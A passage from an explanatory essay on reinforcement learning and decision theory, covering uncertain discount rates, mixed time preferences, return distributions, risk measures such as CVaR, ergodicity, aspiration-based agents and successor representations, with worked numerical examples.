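One test of the method used a simulated taxi that earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, loses 1 per move and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still burns fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10, usually without refuelling. With 9 units, they showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12, and no pickup until about step 18. An observer could see at what fuel level the policy chose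 to refuel first, and that it still left some risk of running out. If the operator raises the penalty for running out to 200, she can recalculate the current policy's value from the stored probabilities, but not from its Q-values.

The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. However, the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy would choose, depending on the event, and reached 0.78 for other actions, which is serious for a probability. Comparing the chosen action with a rejected one is one of the method's main uses, so an operator would need to know when such errors occur. Neither paper tested whether seeing these explanations makes people better at predicting or correcting an agent.

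### Discount rates that nobody has settled

The timing of an action's effects also matters to the choice between actions if the discount rate is uncertain. Economists usually state a yearly discount rate r and multiply a benefit t years away by e^(−rt). In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner who is unsure of the rate should average the resulting multipliers rather than the rates themselves. Suppose that rates of 1 and 7 per cent are equally likely and that a project will bring a benefit of 1 in 200 years. Averaging the multipliers gives the benefit a present value of about 0.068, while averaging the rates gives about 0.0003.

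| Rate | Present value of the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.135 |
| 7 per cent | 0.0000008 |
| 1 or 7 per cent, averaging the two values | 0.068 |
| 4 per cent, the average rate | 0.0003 |

A planner who averages the rates first undervalues the project by a factor of about 200. This is an early collapse of the planner's uncertainty about the rate. The high rate makes distant benefits almost worthless, so nearly all of their average present value comes from the low rate. The single rate that would give the same average value therefore falls as the delay grows, from 3.6 per cent for a benefit in 10 years to 2.3 per cent for one in 50 years and 1.3 per cent for one in 200.

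A planner who has stored only present values at 4 per cent cannot make the correction, because benefits at very different dates can have the same present value. At 4 per cent, a benefit of 0.00035 next year has the same present value as a benefit of 1 received 200 years from now. When both rates are possible, the first is still worth about 0.0003, but the second is worth 0.068.

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that Weitzman's kind of averaging gives the opposite result if the planner compares sums of money at the end of the 200 years. One unit invested today grows to 7.4 at 1 per cent and to 1.2 million at 7 per cent, an average of about 600,000. By this test, a benefit of one unit 200 years from now is worth less than two millionths of a unit today, a discount rate of 6.7 per cent. In 2010 he and Weitzman argued that the conflict disappears if people adjust their saving and spending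 optimally to whatever the rate turns out to be, and that the long-run rate then falls towards its lowest possible value.

Averaging also treats the doubt as uncertainty about a fact, such as the future return on investment. But whether a life in 200 years counts for as much as a life today is a moral question, and it is less clear that a planner should handle disagreement about it by weighting each answer by its probability.

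A falling rate can also make her reverse her plans merely because time has passed. Suppose she must choose between a benefit of 1 in year 100 and a benefit of 2 in year 150. Today these are worth 0.18 and 0.22, so she plans to wait for the larger one. If she still thinks both rates equally likely in year 100, the smaller benefit is then worth 1 and the larger one 0.64, so she takes the smaller.

### Objectives with different discount factors

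The same reversal can occur without any uncertainty when one agent serves several objectives or several people. For example, a household robot might work for a couple, Alice and Bob, who aren't necessarily equally patient. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives this example and illustrates the problem with a case called the Procrastinator's Peril.

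An agent chooses every day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.5 because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. To value a plan, the agent values the play and the work separately and adds the results.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
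| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work, so the agent plays today. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. Although it chooses the best plan each time, it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

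The agent cannot prevent this using the total alone. Of the 3.20, it receives 0.50 today, which leaves 2.70. Tomorrow that remainder will be worth 2.70 / 0.9 = 3.00 if it all comes from work, or 2.70 / 0.5 = 5.40 if it all comes from play. The agent has to keep the two parts separate to know today how it will rate its plans tomorrow.

Pitis proves that no better way of combining the objectives avoids the problem, as long as the combined preferences take no account of the past. He requires four things:

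- Each objective's preferences, and the combined ones, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Today's preferences between plans for tomorrow are the same as tomorrow's (*dynamic consistency*).
- If every objective is indifferent between two plans, the combined preferences are indifferent too (*Pareto indifference*).
- The method works for any set of objectives, and each objective makes some difference to the result.

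No combined preference can meet all four when the discount factors may differ.

The core of the proof starts from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the first and third requirements force the combined value to be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Take two plans that start tomorrow, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between them in V₁ and V₂. From today's standpoint, the combined difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Dynamic consistency requires this to equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂), with the same combined factor γ for every pair of plans. If the plans are equally good by the first objective, D₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If they are equally good by the second, D₂ is 0 and γ must equal γ₁. Both can be true only if the two objectives have the same discount factor. Temporal γ-indifference fails for the same reason, since it allows one multiplier per step and objectives with different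 discount factors require two.

Pitis addresses this by letting the weights depend on the past. After every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective, rather than its whole history.

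This makes the agent consistent, but the first day's preferences then govern all later days. Pitis thinks this gives them too much control, especially if each step stands for a generation of people. He proposes a compromise, *historical discounting*, in which the influence of old weights gradually fades. How quickly it should fade is a moral choice that the mathematics doesn't settle. In his example, the agent's preferences shift over ten days from playing every day to playing occasionally. With no influence from old weights, the agent plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.64 by the first day's standards. If the old weights keep 90 per cent of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.11. The maximum is 3.20, so giving later preferences some influence lowers the value only slightly by the first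 day's standards.

### Deadlines that move

An agent may also learn how much time it has only after it has stored its values. Suppose a traveller can buy a snack worth 3, ready in 5 minutes, or a meal worth 8, ready in 40. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the snack's stored value is 2.85 and the meal's is 5.35. If she then hears that her train leaves in 15 minutes, the meal is worth nothing to her, but it still has the higher stored value. An agent that finds out it will be shut down sooner than expected has the same problem.

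Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, use a similar train example, along with a cup of very hot coffee. The coffee burns anyone who drinks it at once and is delicious a few minutes later, so whether to buy it depends on how long the buyer can wait. They propose that an agent should store a timeline of predicted outcomes and calculate a value only when it needs one:

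V = Σᵢ rᵢ ∫ pᵢ(τ) w(τ) g(τ) dτ

Here pᵢ(τ) is the predicted strength of outcome i after a delay τ, and rᵢ is the value of that outcome. The window w(τ) is large for delays that matter to the agent now and zero for the rest, and g(τ) describes how densely the timeline covers each delay. When the train time changes, the agent changes w but not the predictions.

The agent builds the timeline from a memory of past events. A set of units responds to each event, and each unit's response decays at its own rate. Their combined activity records when the event happened, for the same reason that totals with several discount factors record a schedule of rewards. A second set of units approximately reverses this calculation, so that each unit is most active at a particular delay after the event. The agent then associates each new event with the record of what came before it. After enough experience, the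 agent can use these associations to predict what usually follows the present event, and after how long.

The timeline is logarithmic, with finer detail for the near future than for the distant future. This avoids a problem with γ, which works well only if the designer has guessed the right time scale. With γ = 0.9 per unit of time, an agent prefers $1.20 after 2 units to $1 after 1 unit, but it prefers $1 after 100 units to $30,000 after 200 units. On the logarithmic timeline with no special window, a reward's value is inversely proportional to its delay, so multiplying all the delays by the same factor never changes the ranking of rewards.

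Tiganj and colleagues demonstrated this on small artificial examples. The timeline averages over all the paths that events may take, so judging a particular sequence of later actions still requires a model of the world. They studied only prediction. An agent that acts on its predictions changes what happens next, and therefore the timeline, but they left that case to future work.

### Several time scales in the brain

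Some neuroscientists think that animals store totals for several discount factors. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) provides a precedent, a computer model of an agent made up of many smaller agents, each with its own fixed discount factor. The agent's overall discounting is hyperbolic, meaning that it is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. Weitzman's rate falls with the delay because of the same effect.

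Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Temporal-difference learning uses the same error to update its values, and the classical models assume a single discount factor. But *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in mice performing two tasks, some dopamine neurons respond mainly to immediate rewards and others to rewards much further ahead. Masset told Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that researchers had previously taken this variation for noise. An earlier workshop version, *Multi-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (Masset, 2023), reported that a neuron's discount factor in one task was correlated with its factor in the other, which makes noise unlikely, and the factor seems to be a property of the cell.

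In a second paper in Nature in 2025, Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount delay and how they respond to the size of a reward. From the neurons' brief response to a cue, the researchers reconstructed a map of how large the coming reward was likely to be and when it would arrive. The predicted times correlated with when the mice began to anticipate the reward.

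Studies of other species support this. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect longer or shorter time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* reports a similar pattern in monkeys. One presumed dopamine neuron was fitted with a discount factor of 0.66 per step, and another, nearer the surface of the midbrain, with a factor of 0.

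These findings are good evidence that a population of neurons carries information about timing that no single value could. An experimenter with a computer can decode a timeline from many neurons, but it is less certain that the brain does. The animal may use the different time scales for something else, such as learning fast and slow tasks in separate circuits. The correlation with anticipation in the second Nature paper is the most direct sign that mice use the timing, but it does not show that this signal causes the behaviour. The mouse tasks also involved delays of only seconds, so the results are weak evidence about how people weigh effects years away.

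### Scoring agents by how they progress

People who evaluate AI agents also reduce trajectories to single numbers, usually by recording only whether the agent completed the task. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) measures how much this hides by comparing systems on five families of benchmarks, including software engineering, office work, text adventures and simple simulated worlds. When only final success counted, two systems tied on 74.9 per cent of the tasks on average, because both succeeded or both failed.

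Diaz proposes comparing two trajectories by how soon each reaches a given level of progress. Suppose agent A completes a quarter of a task by step 4 and all of it by step 20, while agent B reaches the same points at steps 6 and 12. Both succeed, so they get the same success score. One of his measures ranks the agents by who was first to reach the highest level of progress that they did not reach at the same time. Here that level is completion, so B ranks higher. Another credits each stretch of progress to the agent that reached its end first. A gets the first quarter and B the remaining three quarters, so B is ahead by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A third compares how long each stretch took. None of these measures needs a discount factor, because each records only which agent was earlier or quicker, not by how much.

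| Method of scoring | Share of comparisons that tie |
|---|---|
| Final success only | 74.9% |
| Final success, divided by the number of steps | 63.4% |
| Final progress, without timing | 49.7% |
| Diaz's three measures | 34% to 35% |

Timing accounts for only part of the improvement. Giving credit for unfinished work, without using timing, reduces ties from about 75 to 50 per cent. Measures that also use timing reduce them to about 35 per cent.

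Fewer ties would not help if the new distinctions were random. Diaz checked this by comparing pairs of runs by the same model, and he found no significant difference between the runs on any of the measures. He also built sets of agents with a known order of quality by adding more and more random actions to an optimal policy. His measures recovered 94 to 96 per cent of the correct comparisons, compared with 12.8 per cent for final success. However, that test favours measures of speed, because many of these agents still reached the goal and differed mainly in how they got there.

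Reporting success and average time side by side does not solve the problem either. In Diaz's example, one system completes all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and another completes four of them in an average of 7.75. The first looks better on both measures, yet the second is faster on all four tasks it completes. The second system's average is higher because it excludes the failed task, which the first system finished in a single step.

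Diaz's measures assume that earlier progress is better and that the recorded milestones reflect real progress, and he acknowledges that neither assumption always holds. An agent that spends ten steps checking its work before it changes a customer's database would score lower than one that makes the same change at once. If the customer cares only that the final result is correct, the two should score the same.

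## What is lost about chance

Even a list of the average reward at each time step would not distinguish Steady from Risky. Without discounting, both total 10 on average, but Steady always reaches 10, while Risky ends at either 30 or −10.

Two common measures of risk describe the difference. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0 for Steady and 400 for Risky, whose total always lies 20 from the mean. Variance treats good and bad surprises alike, so a project that ends at 10 or 50 with equal probability also has a variance of 400, although it never does worse than Steady. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. For the worst half (α = 0.5), it is 10 for Steady and −10 for Risky. For the worst three quarters of Risky, it is 3.33, because a third of that share consists of good outcomes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary mean. Anyone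 who knows the possible totals and their probabilities can compute both measures, but the mean alone is not enough to compute either.

### Carrying the distribution from step to step

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, take the averages out of the Bellman equation and keep the whole return distribution:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

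Here Z is the random return, and =ᴰ means both sides have the same probability distribution. On the right side, the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows them are all random.

A planner still works backwards, but it now passes back a list of returns with their probabilities. To get the list for the preceding state, it multiplies every return by γ, adds the reward, and merges the lists from the possible next states, weighting each list by the probability of reaching that state. With γ = 0.9, the single return on Risky's good branch is 3 at the start of year ten, 5.7 a year earlier and 19.54 at the start of year one. The return on the bad branch reaches −6.51 in the same way, and the planner merges the two returns into a list with two entries, weighted by the probabilities of the coin toss.

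Such lists can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that practical systems have to approximate distributions because the space of distributions is infinite-dimensional. One method keeps N equally weighted representative returns. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that over H steps the error from this method is at most H²Δ/2N, where Δ is the range of a single reward. In the paper's test with 70 steps and 1,000 stored returns, the actual error was about half the bound.

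The return distribution covers chance in the world, but not doubt about whether the agent's model is right. It can also be unstable when the agent chooses between actions. Steady and Risky tie at 6.51, so a tiny error in either estimate decides whether the planner passes back one certain return or two possible returns 26 apart. Bellemare and colleagues show with a similar example that the means converge quickly while the distributions may never settle. Their agent still picked the action with the highest mean. It played Atari games considerably better than an agent that learned only Q-values because it learned better, not because it was more cautious.

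### Averaging utilities and averaging rewards

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms justify averaging utilities, because a utility already includes the attitude to risk, such as the owner's fear of ruin. Averaging rewards is right only for an agent that is *risk-neutral* in reward, meaning it values an uncertain total exactly as much as receiving its average for certain. A designer who uses the owner's money as the reward and has the system average it treats her as risk-neutral, perhaps without noticing.

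Applying her utility to each year's money would not fix this, because whether she is ruined depends on the ten-year total. The planner has to apply the utility at the end, but solving the Bellman equation means settling each later choice before the earlier ones.

### What step-by-step planning can optimize

Marthe and colleagues find that this procedure always identifies the best policy only if the goal meets two conditions. They assume a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and a planner that tracks the full return distribution.

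The first is that adding the same sure amount to two options never changes which is better. Suppose an investor's utility equals her final total if it is positive and three times the total if it is negative. She can take a bet that wins 10 or loses 6 at even odds. If she starts with nothing, the bet's average utility is (10 − 18)/2 = −4, so she should decline. If she is already 6 ahead, she will end with 16 or 0, an average utility of 8, so she should accept rather than keep the 6. Now suppose a coin toss first gives her 6 or nothing. If the state doesn't record the result, the planner must make the same choice either way. Always declining has an average utility of 3 and always accepting has 2, while accepting only after winning the toss would have 4.

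The other condition is a form of the independence axiom, and CVaR violates it. Option A pays 1 for certain, and option B pays 0 or 10 at even odds. The mean of the worse half of outcomes is 1 for A and 0 for B, so a planner that maximizes this mean picks A. If a fair coin toss comes first, with heads paying 100 and tails leading to the choice between A and B, the worse half of all outcomes is everything that follows tails. Its mean is 1 with A and 5 with B, so B is now better, but a planner that works backwards has already discarded it.

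Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous goals that meet both conditions are the average and the *exponential utilities*, or goals that rank options in the same way:

U = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λR) ]

R is the total reward. A negative λ makes the agent cautious, a positive one makes it seek risk, and as λ approaches 0 the formula becomes the plain average. With λ = −0.01, Risky is worth as much as a sure 8.01, and with λ = −0.1 as much as a sure loss of 3.25. Steady is worth 10 in both cases. Exponentials work because exp(λ(a + b)) = exp(λa) × exp(λb), so whatever the agent has already gained multiplies all its options by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. For the same reason, an agent with this goal that declines a bet when poor would also decline it after becoming a billionaire, and few people behave that way.

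The theorem means that keeping the full return distribution does not enlarge the set of goals that this kind of planning can optimize exactly. When the planner chooses between options at a late state, it reduces each option's distribution to a single number, with no record of how the agent got there or what else might have happened.

With discounting, step-by-step planning with a fixed λ fails even in the exponential case, because a bet of a given size counts for less the later it comes. A planner can compensate by changing λ at every step, but its best policy then depends on the date as well as the state. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), no earlier work had used step-by-step planning to find the best policy among those that don't depend on the date.

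### Adding past rewards to the state

The investor's problem disappears if the state records whether she has 6 or nothing. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, generalize this remedy, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced for CVaR in 2011. The agent keeps a running total called its *stock*, c, and updates it after every reward r:

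c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ puts past rewards on the same scale as today's. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 from the previous step counts as 1.11 today, because a reward today has only 0.9 times the weight of one from the previous step. At step t, the stock plus the return still to come equals the original total divided by γᵗ. An agent that optimizes this sum therefore also optimizes the original total, provided that multiplying all totals by the same factor does not change how it ranks them.

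CVaR takes one more step, because it is not an average utility. It can be written as

CVaR = max over k of ( k − E[shortfall below k] / α )

where the shortfall is the amount by which the total misses the threshold k. For a fixed k the planner only has to minimize an average shortfall, and the stock tells it how far the agent still is from k. It then looks for the best k. In the example with the prize of 100, a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5 for B and 10 − 4.5/0.5 = 1 for A. The planner now keeps B, because after tails B misses 10 by 5 on average and A misses it by 9.

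The same method can trade off the average return against breaking limits. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent to play the video game Pong, then made it finish with different chosen scores by changing only its initial stock. However, the stock can take any value in a continuous range, and Marthe and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind need much more computation in practice.

### A bet that grows on average

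The average can mislead most when gains and losses multiply. Suppose a fair coin decides each round whether a player's money grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent. The average growth is 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, and after 100 rounds the average result is about 131 times the stake. But a win and a loss multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If she wins 50 rounds and loses 50, which is the median result, she has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of her stake left. She needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and her chance of that is about 14 per cent. More than half of the average comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which happen about once in 62,000 runs.

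The physicist Ole Peters uses this bet to argue that economists take the wrong average. The 5 per cent gain is an average over many players at a single moment, but one player plays the rounds one after another and in the long run loses about 5 per cent a round, since √0.9 is 0.949. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over many copies equals its average over time in one copy, and the player's wealth is not ergodic. Peters concludes that she should maximize her long-run growth rate. In his view, this rule follows from how wealth accumulates and needs no assumption about her taste for risk.

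Defenders of expected utility reply that their theory doesn't require a player to maximize average money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money is its logarithm. If each round multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, staking everything changes the logarithm by an average of (log 1.5 + log 0.6)/2 = −0.053 a round, so a player with Bernoulli's utility refuses to do it. For this bet, her rule is the same as the growth rule. She stakes a quarter of her money each round, which gives a median of 1.86 times the original sum after 100 rounds.

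The two sides still disagree about someone whose utility is not logarithmic. The economist Paul Samuelson criticized a similar growth rule for investors, objecting that a person who plays a limited number of rounds may reasonably want more safety, or more risk, than the rule allows. His objection seems right. Long-run growth gives many people a good reason to value money logarithmically, but that doesn't mean everyone must. An engineer who accepts the logarithm can keep ordinary reinforcement learning by making each round's reward the change in the logarithm of wealth. These rewards add up to the total growth, so maximizing their average is correct. A fund that spreads its money over ten thousand independent coin tosses every round avoids the problem, because it does grow by nearly 5 per cent a round.

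### Averages ruled by tiny probabilities

An average can also depend almost entirely on a very unlikely event. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ future lives saves a million lives on average, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it to saving 1,000 lives for certain. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) explains that the simplest argument for longtermism, the view that what is best to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, relies on this kind of risk neutrality. If the stakes are large enough, a slight change in the probability of a good future can outweigh everything else. The paper adds that some theories that are not risk-neutral also support longtermism.

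Such an average is very hard to estimate. If each simulation covered a million futures, only about one simulation in a million would contain the rare event, so the simulated average would almost always be 0. If the true chance were one in a quadrillion, the two options would tie at 1,000 lives, and no available evidence could distinguish that chance from the assumed one. A utility with an upper limit prevents tiny chances from dominating the decision, but near the limit it gives almost no weight to additional lives. CVaR at α = 0.5 excludes the rare success.

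### Averages that do not exist

If there is any chance that the future contains infinite value, the expected total of every option may be infinite or undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson examine a principle shared by almost every proposal in this field, that of adding up the differences between outcomes instead of comparing their totals. Suppose one outcome gives the first three people 0, 1 and 1, another gives them 1, 0 and 0, and everyone after them has 1 in both. Both totals are infinite, but subtracting the second outcome from the first, person by person, gives −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros. These differences add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. For risky options, the same method uses the difference in the probability of each level of value for each person. The method needs each person's values, so an agent that stored only two infinite totals could not apply it.

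In other cases the trouble comes from the odds. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described the *Pasadena game* in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the stake is 2ⁿ/n dollars, which she wins if n is odd and pays if n is even. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the possible results contribute these amounts to the average:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

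The terms sum to about 0.69 when added in the order 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Taking two negative terms after each positive one (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) uses the same terms but gives about 0.35. Other orders can give any sum, and nothing in the game's rules makes one order the right one, so the game has no expected value.

If the organizers add a dollar to every result, the new game is plainly better. Comparing the two games result by result shows this, but comparing their expected values cannot, because neither game has one. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran also pointed out that the average result over many plays will probably be close to 0.69, which gives the game a value in a weaker sense. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that options without finite expected values may be a greater challenge to longtermism than infinite value. Reinforcement learning usually excludes such options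 by assumption. Ávila Pires and colleagues, for instance, require the average size of a reward to stay below some fixed limit.

### Aiming for a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent that maximizes a flawed measure tends to take extreme actions, and proposes an agent that doesn't maximize. This agent receives an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, at no more than a euro each.

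With a single quantity, the agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. The agent can reach any expected total from 0 to 10 in the first state, and any from 10 to 30 in the second. The action's range is then 5 to 20. A target of 11 is 40 per cent of the way up this range, so the agent will aim 40 per cent of the way up the range of whichever state it reaches. Its new target will be 4 in the first state or 18 in the second, which average 11. If no single action fits the target, the agent mixes one that would overshoot with one that would undershoot.

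Often many actions fit, and the agent can choose among them by other criteria or partly at random. Dima and colleagues consider random choice itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This differs from *satisficing*, in which an agent accepts any result above a threshold and so may still maximize.

The target applies only to the average, which leaves the original problem in place. A heating system with a target of 20 degrees on average could toss a coin between 0 and 40. Dima and colleagues therefore treat low variance as a separate criterion. To compute it for a given policy, the agent carries the average square of the total, M, back from step to step along with the average V:

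M = E[ r² + 2r V(s′) + M(s′) ]

The variance is M minus the square of the expected total. For Risky, M is 500 and the square of the expected total is 100, so the variance is 400.

An aspiration can also limit the probability of an event, if one of the quantities is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. For example, the owner of the money could ask for at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 5. The state would then have to include the money made so far, as in the work on stock.

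The agent is certain to meet a feasible aspiration only if its model of the world is correct and finite and never returns to an earlier state. The experiments by Dima and colleagues concern how much computation the calculations require, so they provide no evidence that such agents do less harm.

### Two tests from 2026

Two recent studies compare full predictions with single numbers in practice. In *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a self-driving system proposes 64 short trajectories and has to pick one. The baseline, a planner called DrivoR, gives each trajectory a single score. RiSE-Drive simulates each under four possible futures, estimates ten points of the resulting distribution, and ranks the trajectories by

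mean − 0.5 × (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 × spread

where CVaR covers the worst fifth of outcomes and the spread is the standard deviation across the four futures. On the undiscounted totals from the three projects, this formula would give Steady 10 and Risky −2. Because the system applies it last, to complete trajectories, it avoids the problem that CVaR causes for backward planning.

RiSE-Drive scored higher than DrivoR on all three driving benchmarks, with 94.2 against 93.1 on the first, 51.3 against 48.3 on a harder one, and 39.5 against 35.7 in a simulator where the car's actions change what happens next. On the first benchmark, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5, and its score for progress along the route fell from 89.1 to 88.7.

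Most of the improvement came from components other than the risk ranking. Zhao and colleagues started from a simplified scorer and added one component at a time. On the harder benchmark, simulating the futures raised the score from 45.6 to 49.2, and estimating a distribution raised it to 50.6. Ranking by risk added a final 0.7, compared with 0.3 on the first benchmark. The study gives no error bars for these figures, so the evidence for the risk formula is weak.

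*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversations and negotiations. For each of a language model's candidate actions, a second model predicts up to four kinds of response, each with a probability and average results. In one example, a buyer accepts a price of $90 with probability 0.6 and a price of $80 with probability 0.9. The average revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower, so the seller should ask for $80. A seller given only the most likely response would expect the buyer to accept either price, and would ask for $90.

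Pham and colleagues tested whether the full forecast helps beyond its expected values by showing the deciding model either those values alone or those values with descriptions of the likely responses.

| Environment and measure | Full forecast | Expected values only |
|---|---|---|
| Price negotiation, customer's utility | 272.82 | 272.82 |
| Social role-play, goal score | 8.21 | 7.98 |
| Scenes from scripts, goal score | 0.72 | 0.60 |
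| Mediation, change in consensus | 0.0628 | 0.0511 |
| Sharing private information, overall score | 0.2508 | 0.2306 |

In the price negotiation, choosing by the full forecast gave the same result as choosing by the expected value. Utility there is a sum of payoffs, so the expected value is all the choice requires. A filter had also already removed every action whose expected payoff was below the best, which guaranteed a tie. The expected values still depended on the whole forecast. When Pham and colleagues kept only the most likely response, the customer's utility fell to 243.85.

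The descriptions helped in the other four environments, but this is not evidence about risk specifically, because the deciding model may have used them to understand the other party. A separate comparison tests averaging more directly. The score for sharing private information, which combines its parts nonlinearly, rose from 0.2371 to 0.2462 when the system computed the utility of each kind of response before averaging.

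Every participant in these tests was a language model, so the results may not carry over to people. The forecasts also cover rare events poorly. Pham and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of each action to train the predictor, and a response with a 1 per cent chance is missing from 50 samples about 60 per cent of the time.

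## What is lost about which states are reached

Neither a timeline of average rewards nor a return distribution shows which states the rewards come from. This matters when people correct an agent, because they often object to a particular state rather than to the total reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer's door in two steps, either across a lawn or through a car park. A delivery has a reward of 40 and γ is 0.5, so each route has a value of 40 × 0.25 = 10. The customer then decides that every crossing of the lawn should count as −4. A robot that stored only the two values knows that one of them may now be too high, but not which one. Storing the return distributions would not help, because each route has a certain return of 10. The robot can make the correction if it stored how often it expects to be in each place, with later visits discounted:

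| Route | Lawn | Car park | Door | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 10 | 8 |
| Through the car park | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |

The lawn route loses 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the robot takes the car park without any new experience.

### Counting visits

Peter Dayan introduced this way of storing predictions in 1993 and called it the *successor representation*. For each state x, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to x. In a continuous world the chance of hitting any exact point is usually zero, so the *successor measure* counts visits to a set of states X instead:

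M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ is in X)

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, for an agent that starts in s, takes action a and then follows its policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) r(x)

This follows from the average reward at step t, which is the sum over states of P(sₜ = x) r(x). The Q-value discounts these averages and adds them up over time. Adding up over time first, separately for each state, gives the same total, with each state contributing its visits M times its reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes this as separating the dynamics of the world from the reward.

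Each entry of M is also a Q-value in its own right, for an imaginary task with a reward of 1 in state x and 0 everywhere else. An agent can therefore learn the entries by temporal-difference learning, with a Bellman equation for each x:

M(s, a, x) = [1 if s = x, otherwise 0] + γ E[ M(s′, a′, x) ]

The drawback of M is its size. In a world with twenty yes-or-no features, a table of Q-values holds about a million numbers for each action, while a table of M holds about 1.1 trillion, one for every pair of states.

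### Changed rewards, changed routes and changed plans

*Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals might learn about several kinds of reward, gives a derivation that shows what the stored visits depend on. Let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the current policy. Then the values of all states are

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

where I is the table for staying in place. The reward r is not part of M, so when rewards change the agent only has to multiply again. But T appears in every term of M after the first, and T depends both on how the world works and on what the agent plans to do.

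If someone locks the gate between the car park and the door, the robot's stored prediction for the car park route still includes 0.25 visits to the door, so the robot still values the route at 10. If it then finds the locked gate on a trip that begins in the car park, it corrects its predictions for the car park but not those for the starting point. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would correct the starting point's predictions only after the robot has set out from there again.

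An exact and complete table contains enough information to fix this, since T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. The agent could recover the one-step probabilities, change the probability for the gate and recompute M. That is impractical with a trillion entries, and a learned approximation of M may have no usable inverse.

A measure learned for one policy can also mislead the agent when a new reward should change its later choices. Suppose the customer leaves a parcel worth 100 in a shed next to the lawn. Crossing the lawn and turning towards the shed would be worth −4 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.25 = 23. But the stored visits assume that the robot goes from the lawn to the door, not the shed, so the lawn route still has a value of 8 and the robot goes through the car park. If someone put it down on the lawn, it would turn towards the shed, because its predictions for that turn do include the shed. The agent can therefore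 use the measure to improve its next choice, but not to plan for better choices after that.

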